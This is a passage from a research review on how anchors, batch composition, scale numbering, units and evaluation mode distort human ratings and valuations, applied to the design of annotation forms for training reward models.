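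The main evidence against scale distortion comes from *Anchoring without scale distortion* (2021). People considered an anchor for one quantity, answered twelve questions about other values on the same scale, and only then estimated the first quantity. If anchors work by changing what the numbers on a scale mean, the twelve later numbers should have changed their meaning again. But the original anchor still pulled the estimate, and the number people had considered just before estimating made little difference. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds another possible cause, a reluctance to make adjustments that look extreme. People show this reluctance even when the last digit of their phone number determines which adjustments look extreme.

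Röseler and colleagues ran two direct tests of whether changing the response format removes the anchoring effect. In one, 60 people saw a field of letters for two seconds and chose which of two numbers was the count of "b"s. Before some trials they read a hint such as "There are more than 15", and the wrong option was always the one nearer to the hint. The hints did not significantly increase errors, but the results leaned that way, and the experiment had fewer than the planned 100 participants. In the other, 290 people marked the distance between two cities on a line that also showed the anchor. Raising the anchor by 100 km lowered their estimates by about 56 km, so a new format can reverse the usual shift toward the anchor instead of removing it.

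### Digits, bids and noises

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, asked whether arbitrary numbers affect what people think something is worth to them, as well as their guesses about facts they may not know. They showed 55 business students six products with an average retail price of about $70. For each product, they asked the students whether they would buy it for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students could end up buying a product, under rules that rewarded honest bids.

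Students with digits above the median bid 57% to 107% more than the others, depending on the product. These are the average bids for the two computer accessories, with the dollar gap and the ratio between them:

| Students, by last two digits | Trackball | Keyboard | Gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | $8.64 | $16.09 | $7.45 | 1.9 |
| Second fifth | $11.82 | $26.82 | $15.00 | 2.3 |
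| Middle fifth | $13.45 | $29.27 | $15.82 | 2.2 |
| Fourth fifth | $21.18 | $34.55 | $13.37 | 1.6 |
| Highest fifth | $26.18 | $55.64 | $29.46 | 2.1 |

More than 95% of the students valued the keyboard more than the trackball and the better wine more than the ordinary one. Yet the top fifth's average bid for the trackball was higher than the bottom fifth's for the keyboard. Anyone who collected trackball bids only from the top fifth and keyboard bids only from the bottom fifth would conclude that people prefer trackballs. The dollar gap between the products roughly quadruples from the bottom fifth to the top, while the ratio of their bids stays near 2. If an anchor multiplies all of a person's bids by about the same factor, dividing one bid by another removes the anchor's effect, but subtracting one from another does not.

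Ariely and colleagues called this pattern coherent arbitrariness. In their account, a person has a range of acceptable prices and must pick one to answer the first question. A student who has agreed to pay $25 for the ordinary wine will then value the better wine at more than $25. Because her later answers are consistent with the first, an observer could easily mistake them for evidence of a stable underlying value.

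The students may have been guessing at market prices, so five further experiments used experiences that had none. In four of them, people named the smallest payment they would accept to listen to an unpleasant noise. In the first of these four, 132 people heard a high-pitched scream for 30 seconds, so they knew what they were pricing. Some then considered whether they would hear it again for 10 cents, and others for 50 cents. Over nine rounds, they named prices for noises of 10, 30 and 60 seconds. A computer drew a price in each round, and if it exceeded a person's own price, that person heard the noise and received the drawn amount. This rule made it best to answer honestly. The average price was about 40 cents after the low anchor and 60 cents after the high one, an anchoring index of 0.49, and the groups' prices did not converge over the nine rounds. Prices rose with duration in every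 group, and the ratios between a person's prices for different durations did not depend on the anchor.

Another experiment used noises ten times as long and social security digits as anchors. The 90 students asked for an average of $3.55 to listen if their digits were below the median and $5.76 if they were above it. They also ranked the noise among ten other annoyances, such as missing a bus or having a blood test. The digits had no detectable effect on the ranking. This is the best evidence in the series that an anchor can change the amount people ask for without changing how they view the item, though an experiment of this size could miss a modest effect on the ranking.

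An auction version of the experiment suggests that agreement can be a misleading measure of quality. Groups of six to eight people wrote down bids, and the experimenter put all the bids on a board after each round. The anchors were now 10 cents and a dollar. Average bids for the longest noise were 67 cents in the low-anchor groups and $2.11 in the high-anchor groups. Bids within each group moved closer together, but the low-anchor and high-anchor groups again did not converge. Annotators who discuss their scores to improve agreement could likewise settle on whatever level their group started from.

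The last experiment did not involve money. Its 59 participants chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise for durations from ten seconds to eight minutes. Those whose opening question mentioned one minute of noise preferred the noise to the drink up to an average of 82 seconds, while those whose question mentioned three minutes preferred it up to 162 seconds. The anchor had this effect even though participants only made choices, so choices do not protect against anchors when they serve to locate a point on a numerical scale. A form that asks "Would you pay $5 for this answer? And $10?" would be as vulnerable to anchors as one that asks for an amount.

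Anchors can also change the order of the items. In most of these experiments, each person used a single anchor for every item, but in the river experiment by Röseler and colleagues, each person got high hints for some rivers and low hints for others. The two sets of rivers had about the same average length, but people's estimates were 1,567 km higher for the rivers with high hints. An annotator who sees a different suggested score beside each answer is in the same position as these participants.

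### How well the results replicate

Anchoring in factual estimates is among the most dependable findings in psychology. Klein, Ratliff and colleagues (2014), in *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, tested 13 effects on 6,344 people in 36 samples, and ten replicated, including anchoring. They used four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions but told people that the quantity was above or below the anchor, for example that Mount Everest is lower than 45,500 feet. Calculated from average estimates instead of medians, the anchoring index was 0.52 for the height of Everest, 0.47 for daily births in the United States, 0.41 for the population of Chicago and 0.25 for the distance from San Francisco to New York. Because these statements were true, it was reasonable for people to give the anchors some weight.

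Anchoring has replicated less consistently for prices. Bergman and colleagues (2010) obtained results close to the original with Swedish students and a nearly identical design. But Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis (2012) rolled dice in front of 79 students in Los Angeles, asked for selling prices instead of bids, and found almost no effect. Maniadis, Tufano and List (2014) also reported only weak anchoring. Ioannidis and Offerman (2020) tested whether an auction would reduce anchoring in the price of a bottle of wine, but found no anchoring to begin with.

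The difference between buying and selling might explain some of this. *Non-numerical and social anchoring in consumer-generated ratings* (Oezcelik and Tolksdorf, 2023) cites a 2013 experiment by Sugden and colleagues in which anchors moved buying prices more than selling prices. This can't be the whole explanation, because the people who priced the noises were sellers too, and the original effect on them was large. People might also treat their own digits as a hint from the experimenter but dismiss dice. In a 1999 experiment by Chapman and Johnson, about a third of the participants did say that their social security digits were informative, but the digits influenced them less than the others, which counts against this idea.

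The successful experiments found effects of similar size, about one standard deviation. For factual estimates, the test statistics that Röseler and colleagues report for their 368 participants imply a difference of about 1.1 standard deviations between the high-anchor and low-anchor groups. For valuations, the same calculation gives about 0.9 for the noises with anchors of 10 and 50 cents, and 1.1 for the longer noises with digits as anchors. Later experiments kept finding large effects on estimates, but the effects on prices often shrank to almost nothing.

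*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effect sizes, estimates that judgments made with high and low anchors differ by an average of 0.825 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from 0.765 to 0.884. At that difference, the typical person in the high-anchor group gives a higher answer than about 80% of the low-anchor group. The average remains large after heavy corrections for publication bias. But about 94% of the variation between results reflects real differences between the studies, so the average is not a reliable estimate of the effect on an annotation form. The effect is smaller or absent when the anchor is a random number, when it measures something other than what people are judging, when it is merely present on the page, and when people have incentives to be accurate.

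These exceptions cover the heading "Case 85" above the ibuprofen question. *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, a post on a replication blog, disputes earlier reports that unrelated numbers shift judgments just by being in view. It notes that a meta-analysis and new experiments by Shanks and colleagues (2020) led to the same conclusion. A case number is therefore probably harmless. Numbers that an annotator has to consider as possible answers deserve more suspicion, such as a pre-filled score, another annotator's rating or the starting bid in a survey.

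### The pull of earlier ratings

Oezcelik and Tolksdorf tested the effect of suggested ratings in an online experiment with 246 people. Each participant rated a product on a slider that showed an interval. Participants knew that the product's true quality was equally likely to lie anywhere in the interval, and they earned more the closer their rating was to the true quality, so the best rating was the middle of the interval. The slider showed no numbers, and the task ran for twelve rounds without feedback. One group saw no suggested rating. The others saw one that they could accept or change, set at the top of the slider, at the bottom, or at the average rating from their group of five in the previous round.

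A suggestion at the top raised ratings above those of the group without suggestions, while one at the bottom made no difference. Seeing the group's average from the previous round also raised ratings, even though each round's interval was drawn independently and the average therefore had no bearing on the correct answer. This effect came from high averages. Participants trusted the group average more than the fixed suggestions, and among those who saw the average, trust explained the bias. If annotators behave the same way, showing them colleagues' scores for earlier answers could spread generous ratings through a batch more readily than harsh ones.

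People's own earlier answers also matter. Ariely and colleagues played 44 students three different noises, each after a different anchor. One group considered 10 cents, then 50, then 90, and the other considered the same amounts in reverse. These are the average prices they asked for, in cents:

| Order of anchors | First noise | Second noise | Third noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 50, 90 | 33.5 | 43.5 | 45.3 |
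| 90, 50, 10 | 72.8 | 63.2 | 63.1 |

Both groups had just considered 50 cents when they priced the second noise, but their prices remained about 20 cents apart. By the third noise, both groups had seen the same three anchors, and the group that had just considered 90 cents asked for less than the group that had just considered 10 cents. The students then chose between another 30 seconds of the noise and 30 seconds with a finger in a vise. They chose the noise 72% of the time in the rising order and 64% in the falling order, a difference that could easily be due to chance in such a small sample.

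The order of the noises also affected the prices people asked in the experiment with the longer noises. On average, people asked $5.16 for the longest noise when it came first and $7.15 when it came last, after two shorter ones. They asked $3.78 for the shortest noise when it came first and $2.01 when it came last. The price of the longest noise was therefore about 1.4 times that of the shortest in the two groups' first answers, and about 3.6 times in their last answers. The first answers were close together because people had nothing to compare the noise with, and later answers spread out as people took the differences between the noises into account.

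Not every earlier number has this influence. In *Anchoring without scale distortion*, the answer just before an estimate hardly affected it. In *Anchoring in sequential judgments*, Frederick and Mochon (2013) argue that anchoring occurs outside the standard design under much narrower conditions than some theories imply, but much broader conditions than others imply. The results with the noises suggest that an annotator's first scores deserve the most attention, since they may set the level of her later ones.

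A developer can reduce anchoring bias without knowing which explanation is right. If each annotator sees the answers in a different random order, the first answer shifts their ratings in different ways, and averaging the ratings reduces the effect. Varying the starting position on a slider does the same. Choosing annotators who resist anchors is less promising. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2022) drew on more than 50,000 estimates and found that existing methods can't reliably measure how susceptible an individual is.

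### From guesses and prices to judgments of text

Most of these participants were students or online volunteers who answered a few questions about things they had no practice in judging. Annotators have the whole text in front of them, often with guidelines that describe what each score means, and people who know more should rely less on an anchor. The low index for the distance between San Francisco and New York fits this idea, if Americans know that distance better than they know the number of daily births. But *What have I just done?* reports that anchors affected people's judgments of their own recent behavior as much as their judgments of other people's. Hearing the noise before pricing it didn't protect people from the anchor either. None of these experiments trained people to apply a written standard, so they can't show whether guidelines would make annotators less susceptible to anchors.

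These experiments also don't show whether an anchor changes how people rank two answers to the same prompt, which is the question that matters most for a reward model. Participants priced items with an obvious order, since a longer noise is worse and a better keyboard or wine is better. Two answers about ibuprofen can differ in accuracy, tone and length at once. If an annotator is nearly indifferent between them, a suggested score might determine which of those qualities the annotator counts, and switching to pairwise comparison could not undo that change of opinion. Testing this would require randomly varying the suggested scores in a real annotation task, then asking the same annotators to choose between the answers with no scores shown. Experiments on evaluating dialogue systems come closer to this test than the experiments with wheels or noises.

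These experiments were also brief. The longest series of judgments covered a few dozen items and took well under an hour, while an annotator may score answers for weeks. The first price a student named for a noise still influenced the third, but no participants returned the next day to name another, so the experiments don't show whether the influence lasts that long.

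## Laboratory experiments with scales, comparison sets and units

Even if a developer keeps suggested scores off an annotation page, annotators still need a rating scale, and they usually see other answers before and after the one they are rating. The scale and the other answers can each change a rating by more than a full point, even if the annotator's opinion of the answer stays the same.

### The other answers in the batch

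When people rate a series of items, their ratings depend on which items are in the series. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, summarizes his range-frequency theory of this effect. In the theory, a rating is a compromise between two measures of an item's position in its batch:

J = wR + (1 − w)F

R is how far the item lies along the range from the worst item to the best, and F is the fraction of the batch that ranks below it. The weight w and the judgment J both lie between 0 and 1. People then stretch J to fit the scale on the form, so on a scale from 1 to 7 the score is 1 + 6J.

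Suppose we could measure the true quality of answers on a scale from 0 to 100, and w is 0.5. An annotator rates an answer of quality 60 in a batch that spans the whole scale, with 60% of the answers below it. R and F are both 0.6, so J is 0.6 and the score is 4.6. Another annotator rates the same answer in a batch that runs from 50 to 100, with 20% of the answers below it. R is 10/50, or 0.2, and F is also 0.2, so the score is 2.2. If the developer pools the two batches, the copy of the answer from the weaker batch will seem far better than the identical copy from the stronger one.

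Within one batch, the theory never reverses the order of two answers, because R and F both rise with quality. The gap between them does change:

J(A) − J(B) = w × (quality gap)/(range) + (1 − w) × (fraction of the batch between them)

Suppose answers A and B have qualities of 70 and 60 in a batch that spans 0 to 100. Their scores differ by 0.45 points if 5% of the batch lies between them, and by 1.8 points if half of it does. A reward model trained with squared error would learn a gap four times as wide in the second case, though neither answer has changed.

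Parducci tested the theory by having people turn over cards to win small amounts of money and rate each win from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). One group's wins ranged from 1 to 21 cents, with most near the top of that range. The other group's wins ranged from 7 to 27 cents, with most near the bottom. Both groups averaged 14 cents per win, but the average rating was 4.5 in the first group and 3.4 in the second. With w at 0.5, the formula predicts 4.5 and 3.5. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average rating as high as 4.5.

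The formula also implies that better results can lower the average rating. Parducci calculates that if half of the first group's 21-cent wins had been 30-cent wins, the average would have dropped from 4.5 to 4.0, because the new maximum makes every other win look smaller. A developer who tracks average scores over time could see a similar drop when a model starts to write occasional brilliant answers.

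Other experiments used the sizes of squares, the sweetness of drinks and plain numbers. In each of the ten comparisons that Parducci lists, an item near the middle of the range got a lower rating when most of the batch was near the top. The difference was 11% to 42% of the scale, or 0.7 to 2.5 points on a scale from 1 to 7.

These participants had little besides the batch to guide them. Annotators who have studied an example of a 3 and an example of a 6 should depend on the batch less, and the right value of w for judging text is unknown. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) applied the theory to a task closer to annotation, in which people rated hypothetical students on their exam scores, but an exam score is already a number, unlike an answer about ibuprofen. The theory also seems to fit immediate ratings better than memories. In *How many calories were in those hamburgers again*, people recalled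 values they had seen earlier, and a rival model based on how densely the values cluster fitted the results better.

If the theory is roughly right, a developer can reduce the problem by including the same very bad answer and the same very good answer in every batch. The example answer would then have an R of 0.6 in both batches. Its score in the stronger batch would rise from 2.2 to 3.4, closer to the 4.6 it got in the weaker one. The remaining difference comes from F, and only batches with a similar mix of answers would remove it.

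### The numbers printed on the scale

The numbers beside a rating scale's labels can change what the labels mean to people. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which interviewers asked 1,032 German adults how successful they had been in life. Everyone answered on an 11-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful", numbered from 0 to 10 for some people and from −5 to +5 for others. On the 0 to 10 scale, 34% placed themselves at the midpoint or below, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 scale. With both scales coded from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3 respectively.

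Schwarz and colleagues think that people use the numbers to work out what the question means. People take "not at all successful" to mean an absence of success when it is next to a 0, but outright failure when it is next to a −5, so someone who has done all right picks a higher point on the second scale. The effect was about as strong in a follow-up where 101 students rated their parents, which suggests that it doesn't come only from reluctance to give oneself a negative score. Another 22 students read a stranger's answer to a question about satisfaction with his health and guessed how often he had seen a doctor in the past month. They guessed 2.2 visits if he had marked −4 on the scale from −5 to +5, and 1.0 if he had marked the equivalent 1 on the scale from 0 to 10. This last experiment was small, but the students were judging a stranger, so they had no motive to make themselves look good.

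The result also holds for judgments of other people. For *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales*, Schwarz (1994) surveyed people about six politicians through 299 telephone interviews and 138 mailed questionnaires. The politicians got better ratings on the scale from −5 to +5 with both methods.

Adding 4 to ratings from −3 to +3 may not make them equivalent to ratings from 1 to 7. An annotator may give a useless answer about ibuprofen a 1 on the 1-to-7 scale but a 0 on the −3-to-+3 scale, where she saves −3 for answers that would harm the user. Adding 4 turns her 0 into a 4, not the 1 she gave on the other scale. Subtracting a constant would not correct the difference, because an excellent answer gets the top score on both scales. Schwarz and colleagues recommend negative numbers when a scale runs between opposites, and only zero and positive numbers when it measures how much of one quality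 is present. The comparison scale in HelpSteer3-Preference follows this advice, since its two ends stand for opposite verdicts.

Answer options that describe amounts have a similar effect. Schwarz (1987) describes a 1985 experiment in which people were asked how many hours of television they watched per day. One list ran from "up to ½ hour" to "more than 2½ hours", and another started at "up to 2½ hours". People who saw the second list reported watching more. The two experiments in *Response scales* had only 132 and 79 participants, but the effect was one of the ten that Klein and colleagues replicated.

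The likely reason is that few people know exactly how much television they watch, so they take the middle of the list as typical and place themselves around it. Annotators could guess in the same way if a rubric's options for the number of errors in an answer start at "up to 3". They can count obvious mistakes, so the effect should be smaller for those than for vague ones such as "unclear passages".

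### Scales without a shared unit

The scales described so far have two ends, but a scale of loudness or dollars has a zero and no top, so people must decide how large a number to use. Stevens, whose classification of scales appeared earlier, studied such judgments with a method called magnitude estimation. In the usual version, the experimenter plays a noise, says its loudness is 5, and asks people to rate other noises in proportion, so a noise that sounds twice as loud gets a 10. The 5, which psychologists call a modulus, gives everyone the same unit.

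Without a modulus, each person picks a unit. One listener may call a noise 200 while another calls it 10. If the next noise sounds two and a half times as loud to both, they will answer 500 and 25. The listeners agree perfectly about the ratio, but an average of their raw numbers mostly reflects the listener who likes large numbers. If everyone rates several items, the developer can remove this difference by taking logarithms, which turn each person's unit into a constant:

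log(answer) = log(personal unit) + log(value) + error

Subtracting the logarithms of a person's answers from each other then cancels the constant, since log 500 − log 200 equals log 25 − log 10. This correction is impossible when each person rates only one item, as jurors do when they decide a single case.

*Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein, 1998) uses this idea to explain why American juries award such different amounts in punitive damages, the money a defendant pays as a punishment on top of compensation. *Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) gives a less technical account of the same experiment. The researchers recruited 899 people from the voter rolls of a Texas county. Each person read ten short cases in which an injured customer had sued a company, and the compensation was always $200,000. One group rated how outrageous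 the company's behavior was, and another rated how severely the company deserved to be punished, both on a scale from 0 to 6. A third group set the punitive damages in dollars.

To see how well juries would agree, Sunstein and colleagues drew random sets of 12 people and took the median of each set as its verdict. They did this for 28 versions of the cases, repeated the whole process with new juries, and calculated the correlation between the two sets of verdicts:

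| What the simulated juries reported | Correlation, juries of 12 | Correlation, juries of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Outrage, 0 to 6 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Punishment, 0 to 6 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| Damages in dollars | 0.42 | 0.80 |

Juries needed 30 members to agree on dollar awards about as closely as juries of 12 agreed on the rating scales. People's moral views did not cause the disagreement. Groups that differed in gender, ethnicity, income or age ranked the cases almost identically by deserved punishment, with correlations from 0.96 to 0.99. But in one case with an average punishment rating of 5.1 out of 6, the median award was $2 million, and 95% of simulated juries would have awarded between $500,000 and $15 million.

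The ratings even predicted the community's dollar awards better than the dollar juries did. Sunstein and colleagues fitted a formula that converts punishment ratings into dollars, and compared its results with the median award of everyone who had judged the case. In the typical case, a dollar jury's error was about 2.2 times that of a punishment jury whose rating was converted with the formula. They fitted and tested the formula on the same people, which makes it look somewhat more accurate than it would be on new people. Still, a developer who needs answers in dollars could similarly collect ratings from all annotators and estimate the conversion once from a large sample.

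The experiment does not prove that the missing modulus caused the disagreement, because the dollar scale also had no upper limit and people had little experience of setting damages. Sunstein and colleagues describe more direct evidence from an experiment by Michael Saks and colleagues (1997). When people setting awards for pain and suffering learned the average award for similar injuries, or saw four examples, their awards varied much less. But their awards then depended on the figures they were shown. Sunstein and colleagues make the same point about the amount a plaintiff demands, which can make awards more predictable but no less arbitrary.

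Part of the disagreement also comes from a few enormous awards, which dominate a correlation in raw dollars. Sunstein and colleagues accept an earlier finding that the logarithms of real awards are fairly predictable, but reply that companies have to pay the actual dollar amounts. A developer, unlike a court, can take logarithms before training.

People agree closely on a scale from 0 to 6, but the scale can hide differences between severe cases because it has little room at the top. Two of the cases against large companies got average punishment ratings of 5.1 and 4.9, while their median awards were $2 million and $560,000. The difference in dollars might be noise, since the ranges for the two cases overlap widely, or it might reflect a real difference in severity that people could not express because both ratings were near the maximum. An annotator faces the same limit if she gives a good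 answer the top score of 7 and then reads a much better one.

Dollar awards also rose with company size, averaging about $1.01 million against large companies and about $526,000 against medium-sized ones, though company size had no significant effect on outrage or punishment ratings. People apparently thought it takes more dollars to punish a large company as severely as a medium-sized one, so a dollar is not a fixed unit of punishment, even for a single juror.

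Exxon, which had an obvious interest in limiting punitive damages, funded the study, and *Experimental Simulations and Tort Reform* raises serious methodological objections to this research program. Critics have questioned the study's relevance to real trials because participants read brief summaries, heard no lawyers and did not deliberate. The follow-up book, *Punitive Damages*, describes experiments with more than 600 mock juries, which again tended to agree in their moral judgments but gave erratic awards. These experiments answer the objection about deliberation but not the objection that the setting was unrealistic. The simplified design is less of a drawback for annotation, where people also read short texts and answer alone.

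### Ratios to a reference item

Asking people how many times better one item is than another should give them a shared unit, which dollars do not. It also records the size of a difference directly, unlike a single choice.

Nuño Sempere (2022), in *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*, tried this with six researchers from effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Each spent one to two hours on an app that showed pairs drawn from 15 very different research documents and asked for their relative value. Moss (2022), in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*, proposes a statistical model for turning such answers into a value for each document. The basic idea is that

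log(ratio of X to Y) = log(value of X) − log(value of Y) + error

If people's answers are consistent, it doesn't matter which document is the reference item. Someone who values X at 10 times Y, and Y at 10 times Z, should value X at 100 times Z.

Sempere found that answers varied greatly between researchers, and also within the same researcher when the app presented similar comparisons in different ways. This suggests that the answers depended on which items the researchers were comparing. Six people are too few to measure how much they did, and a proper test would randomly assign different reference items to different people. Sempere thinks the researchers may not have had well-developed views on the value of the documents. In that case they had no stable opinions for the method to distort, and a better reference item would not have helped.

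A shared reference item also doesn't limit how widely people spread their answers. According to the discussion of Sempere's results, one researcher's values spanned 5.1 orders of magnitude, so the best document was worth about 130,000 times the worst. Another's spanned 12.6 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 4 trillion. The average span was 7.6 orders of magnitude. If a developer averaged the logarithms, the second researcher would have about two and a half times as much influence as the first on the gaps between documents. One commenter suggested rescaling everyone's logarithms to the same spread, but like standardizing ratings, that would erase real differences of opinion.

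Ratios also require positive values. If an answer about ibuprofen gives a dangerous dose, the man would be better off with no answer, so its value is negative and asking "how many times better is A?" doesn't make sense. This difficulty comes up in the same discussion of Sempere's results, because some of the estimated averages were not positive and so had no geometric mean. Annotators judging decent everyday answers might rarely face it, but in safety training many answers could be worse than no answer.

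### Choosing, pricing and matching

A unit can even reverse how people rank two items. Suppose one bet offers a 90% chance of $10 and another offers a 10% chance of $90, so both pay $9 on average. Many people choose the safer bet but ask a higher price to sell the riskier one. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic described these reversals in 1971. Tversky, Slovic and Kahneman later traced them mainly to people overpricing the riskier bet. A plausible reason is that asking for a price in dollars draws people's attention to the dollars they could win.

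Amos Tversky, Shmuel Sattath and Slovic studied another kind of reversal in 1988, between choosing and matching. In a matching task, a person fills in the number that would make two options equally good. Suppose answer A lists the warning signs of bleeding in 200 words, and answer B omits them but is only 80 words long. An annotator chooses A because safety matters more to her than length. But when asked what length would make A only as good as B, she writes "150 words". This implies that she prefers B to the 200-word A, contradicting her choice. Tversky and colleagues proposed that people give the most important attribute more weight when they choose than when they match. If annotators do the same, a reward model trained on their choices would give safety more weight relative to length than one trained on their matching answers.

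Such results may arise from how many options people see at once, rather than because choosing and scoring draw out different preferences. People usually see both options when they choose and often consider one at a time when they name a price. *How does preference reversal appear and disappear* reports two experiments with gambles that separate the effect of the task from the effect of seeing the options together. People who saw the gambles separately preferred the riskier kind whether they chose or named selling prices, and people who saw them together preferred the safer kind. If this holds for text, a developer could get scores that mostly agree with choices by showing annotators both answers before they score either one.

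### Seeing one answer or two

*The Evaluability Hypothesis* (Hsee, 1996) distinguishes joint evaluation, in which people see the options side by side, from separate evaluation, in which they see each one alone. Hsee hypothesizes that some attributes are hard to evaluate without a comparison, so they have little influence in separate evaluation. In four experiments with college students, he showed that people's preference between two options can change between joint and separate evaluation if one option is better on a hard-to-evaluate attribute and the other on an easy-to-evaluate one.

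In a later experiment, Hsee (1998) found that people who saw only one of two sets of dishes valued a set of 24 intact dishes more than a set with the same 24, seven more intact ones and a few broken ones. The larger set was better, since its owner could throw away the broken dishes and still have more intact ones. But people who saw only that set had no reason to think that 31 intact dishes was a lot, and they could easily see that broken dishes are bad. When people saw both sets together, they preferred the larger one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein review many studies that found such reversals between joint and separate evaluation.

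Annotators who score answers one at a time may likewise penalize a thorough answer for two clumsy sentences and give a higher score to a short, polished answer that omits half the warnings. The omission is hard to notice until another answer includes the missing ones. A factual claim, such as a maximum dose of ibuprofen, may also look fine by itself, but if another answer gives a different dose, the annotator knows that at least one is wrong and can check.

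The damages experiment contains a less extreme example. Participants judged their first case alone and then nine more together. Cases judged alone got ratings nearer the middle of the scale, because comparison made serious cases seem more serious and mild ones milder. It did not change people's basic moral views. Scores given to answers judged one at a time may therefore understate the differences between them, and a reward model trained on those scores would learn a weaker preference.

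Separate evaluation can be a better guide than joint evaluation, because the man with the stomach ache will read only one answer. If annotators prefer one of two answers for a subtle difference in tone that no one would notice without comparing them, training on their choices makes the model better at something users don't perceive. This objection to joint evaluation is stronger for style than for accuracy and safety, where it is weak because a wrong dose harms the man whether or not he notices it.

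*Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations With Multiple Alternatives* (2017) reports that adding a third option changed the preference reversal. Results from experiments with two options may therefore not apply to annotators who rank four or more answers at once.

### Units in the material people read

Side-by-side comparison can also make people more sensitive to arbitrary units. In *How to make a 29% increase look bigger*, Briers, Pandelaere and Lembregts (2011) found that people were more likely to switch to the better option when the same information was given in units that produced larger numbers. A nine-year warranty is 29% longer than a seven-year one. In months, the warranties are 108 and 84, and a difference of 24 looks larger than a difference of 2. In one experiment, people chose between an apple and a chocolate bar. The apple had 187 fewer kilocalories, or 782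 fewer kilojoules, and more people chose it when they saw kilojoules.

In *Is bigger always better*, Cadario (2016) replicated the effect with cars' carbon emissions and found that people who are good with numbers may be more prone to it, so hiring mathematically skilled annotators would be a poor defense. Reminding people that the information could appear in other units works better, and eliminated the effect in experiments by Briers and colleagues.

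*The role of evaluation mode on the unit effect* (Schley, Lembregts and Peters, 2017) reports three studies in which the unit effect appeared when people saw options together and weakened when they saw them one after the other. Schley and colleagues explain that people who compare two options tend to ignore what the options share, including the unit, and look only at the numbers. A pairwise comparison can thus help an annotator notice that an answer lacks a warning, but it can also make her overreact to a difference in length when it is given in characters instead of words.

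A developer can avoid this by not displaying such figures, or by giving them in two units. Numbers within the answers are harder to control. If one answer gives a side effect's frequency as 1 in 100 and the other gives it as 10 in 1,000, an annotator may think the two answers disagree about the risk. These experiments tested numbers that people read, so they don't show whether annotators would exaggerate differences more when writing scores from 0 to 100 than when writing scores from 0 to 5.

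## Valuation in money: surveys and a labelling study

Asking people for an amount of money combines both problems from the laboratory, because a suggested number can pull the answer and people must also decide how large a number to use. Economists have asked for such amounts for decades because many things people care about have no market price. They use contingent valuation, a survey of what people would pay for something like clean air or the survival of a rare bird. *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies* (Johnston, Boyle and colleagues, 2017) dates the method's first known use to 1963 and puts the number of studies by 2011, including those with closely related methods, at 7,500 or more. Courts and governments act on the results, so critics have searched hard for distortions. Their findings bear directly on a proposal in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum,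 2025) to train language models on what annotators would pay for a better answer.

### Four ways to ask for a price

Suppose economists want to know what it is worth to keep birds from drowning in oil ponds. They could ask in four ways:

| Format | Question | Typical distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | What is the most you would pay? | Erratic and exaggerated amounts |
| Bidding game | Would you pay $20? If so, would you pay $30? | Pull toward the starting bid |
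| Payment card | Which of these amounts, from $0 to $100, is the most you would pay? | Influence of the card's range |
| Referendum | Would you vote for the program if it cost you $20? | Too many yes votes, especially at high prices |

Although the open-ended question avoids suggesting a number, Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, advised the US government against it. People almost never have to put a price on a public good, so trivial details of the survey may sway them, and they can name a huge sum to make a point without having to pay it. Johnston and colleagues add that the format is not incentive compatible, meaning that answering honestly is not always a respondent's best strategy.

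In a bidding game, the interviewer raises or lowers the price until the answer changes. Samples (1985), in *A Note On The Existence Of Starting Point Bias In Iterative Bidding*, tried starting bids from $1 to $8,000 and consistently found that they affected the final bids. He discusses two explanations from earlier work, that people tire of a long game and stop before they reach their real price, and that they take the starting bid as a hint about what is reasonable. Boyle, Bishop and Welsh, in *Starting Point Bias in Contingent Valuation Bidding Games*, found the bias in three surveys but not in a simulated market, and suggest that it may arise because the surveys are hypothetical. However, real payment does not reliably remove the bias, since the students who bid on keyboards and wine could end up buying them and their bids still followed their social security digits.

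A first offer can influence how much people say they would give up, even for a good they know well, such as their own health. Burone and Leitner (2025), in *Correcting for Starting Point Bias in the Elicitation of Willingness to Pay*, tested this in an online survey of 1,494 people in Spain. Each person chose between their present life and a life in perfect health with less money to spend. The first offer cut their spending by 12.5%, 25% or 50%, chosen at random. After a second offer, adjusted to their first answer, they stated the exact sacrifice they would accept. Burone and Leitner estimate the influence of the first offer at 0.30 to 0.42, where 0 would mean no influence. The second offer had no significant effect. High first offers had less influence on highly educated people and on those who said they could imagine the alternative life.

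In the same survey, many people gave answers that conflicted between formats. Of the 1,184 people who remained after quality checks, nearly a third first stated an amount outside the range implied by their own two choices. Another 13% stated a negative amount, as if they would have to be paid to become healthy. Some had probably misunderstood the question, which is a risk on any form that asks for an unfamiliar kind of number.

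A payment card asks people to pick what they would pay from a list of amounts. Whynes, Wolstenholme and Frew (2004), in *Evidence of range bias in contingent valuation payment scales*, asked about bowel cancer screening using a card that went up to either £100 or £1,000. The average answer was over 30% higher with the £1,000 card. In a national survey on preventing oil spills, Skeie, Lindhjem and colleagues (2025), in *How Sensitive are Environmental Values to Payment Card Design in Contingent Valuation?*, found differences of up to 43% between card designs. *A Test for Payment Card Biases* (1996) compared four cards with very different ranges and midpoints, on which the amounts grew exponentially, and found a bias only when a card left out high amounts that people might have wanted to choose. The £100 card may have had this fault, in which case the gap arose more because it capped answers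 than because the £1,000 card inflated them. A developer who offers annotators a list of prices should therefore make it extend well beyond what anyone is likely to pick.

### The pull of the offered price

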